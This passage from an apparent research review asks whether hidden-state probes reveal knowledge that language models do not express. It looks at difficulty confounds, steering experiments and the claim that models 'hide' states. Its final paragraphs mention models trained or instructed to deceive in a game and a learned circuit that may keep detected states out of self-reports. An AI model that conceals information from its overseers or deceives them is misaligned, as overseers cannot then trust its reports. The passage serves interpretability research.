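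### Where difficulty can still explain the gap

Differences in difficulty can make a probe outperform the margin even when both contain the same verdict. Suppose a model gives these margins when it judges conclusions to an easy problem and a hard one.

| | Valid conclusion | Invalid conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 6 | 4 |
| Hard problem | 3 | 1 |

All the margins are positive, so the model always answers YES. Within each problem, the valid conclusion has the higher margin. But the valid conclusion to the hard problem has a lower margin than the invalid conclusion to the easy one, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. A probe that also detects difficulty can subtract the effect of difficulty and reach an AUROC of 1. The probe then scores 0.25 higher because it corrects for difficulty, not because it finds a verdict that the margin lacks.

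This could account for part of the gap in Villuri and colleagues' logic experiment, even though each problem has one valid and one invalid conclusion. Comparing the two margins for each problem would test this explanation. Difficulty is a more direct concern in their experiment with freely written conclusions, where four features of the question's difficulty, including the number of premises, predicted correctness on new data better than any probe of hidden states from before the answer began.

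The medical probe also reads the activation before the model answers, so its small advantage over P(True) can only come from information about the question. In *TRAPSBench*, unanswerable questions are by definition impossible, so a probe for extreme difficulty could separate them from answerable ones. One test would be to run the probe on answerable questions that the model always gets wrong. If they get the same scores as unanswerable ones, the probe is probably detecting difficulty.

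*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives the model clean and corrupted contexts for the same problem. This controls for the problem's difficulty, but the corrupted value can still differ from the clean one in size, units or number of digits. The paper therefore also tests its probe on kinds of error absent from the training data.

### Knowing, feeling and hiding

Three results together make the best case that a model "knows" more than it expresses. *Inside-Out* ranked answers to the same question more accurately from hidden states than from the output. Planted states can affect a model's choices while the visible text stays fixed, so the model itself, and not just an outside classifier, can use at least some unspoken information. The small logic model could also reach the right verdicts after a few examples or some reasoning.

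A probe learns from labels that the model never receives, and the model may have no way to use what the probe extracts. To show that the model knows this information in a stronger sense, we would need evidence that it can use it for other purposes, such as correcting an error or choosing an action. A difference in activations is even weaker evidence than a successful probe. *When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress* (Zhao, Han and Hovy, 2026) found that activations shifted more when a rejected caption changed the meaning than when it changed only the wording. The models still chose correctly, and the researchers don't treat the shift as evidence of failure. A model presumably has to represent a wrong caption to reject it.

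The strongest evidence for "feels" is the behaviour Berg and Kaiser observed, especially the removal of negative steering. Researchers use similar behaviour to identify good and bad states in animals. But the steering vector came from descriptions of human feelings, and a model could act on the associations of those descriptions without feeling anything. Berg and Kaiser say their results don't establish that the model has any experience.

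Saying that the model "hides" a state is a stronger claim than either, because it implies that something prevents the model from expressing information it could otherwise express. Ferrara describes some evidence of such a mechanism in work by Macar and colleagues, which traced the detection of injected concepts to a circuit whose default negative response emerged during training on human preferences. A learned default like this could keep a state out of self-reports even when the model can detect it.

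The misplaced threshold in the logic experiment doesn't look like concealment, because the 0.6B model already leaned heavily towards YES before instruction training, with margins 2.6 standard deviations above zero. Concealment would be more plausible if the model gave some people the information and withheld it from others in a way that served a goal. Jayabahu's ally and rival game has that structure, but the researcher trained or instructed those models to deceive. A probe that beats a fixed answer to a neutral question gives no evidence about motive.
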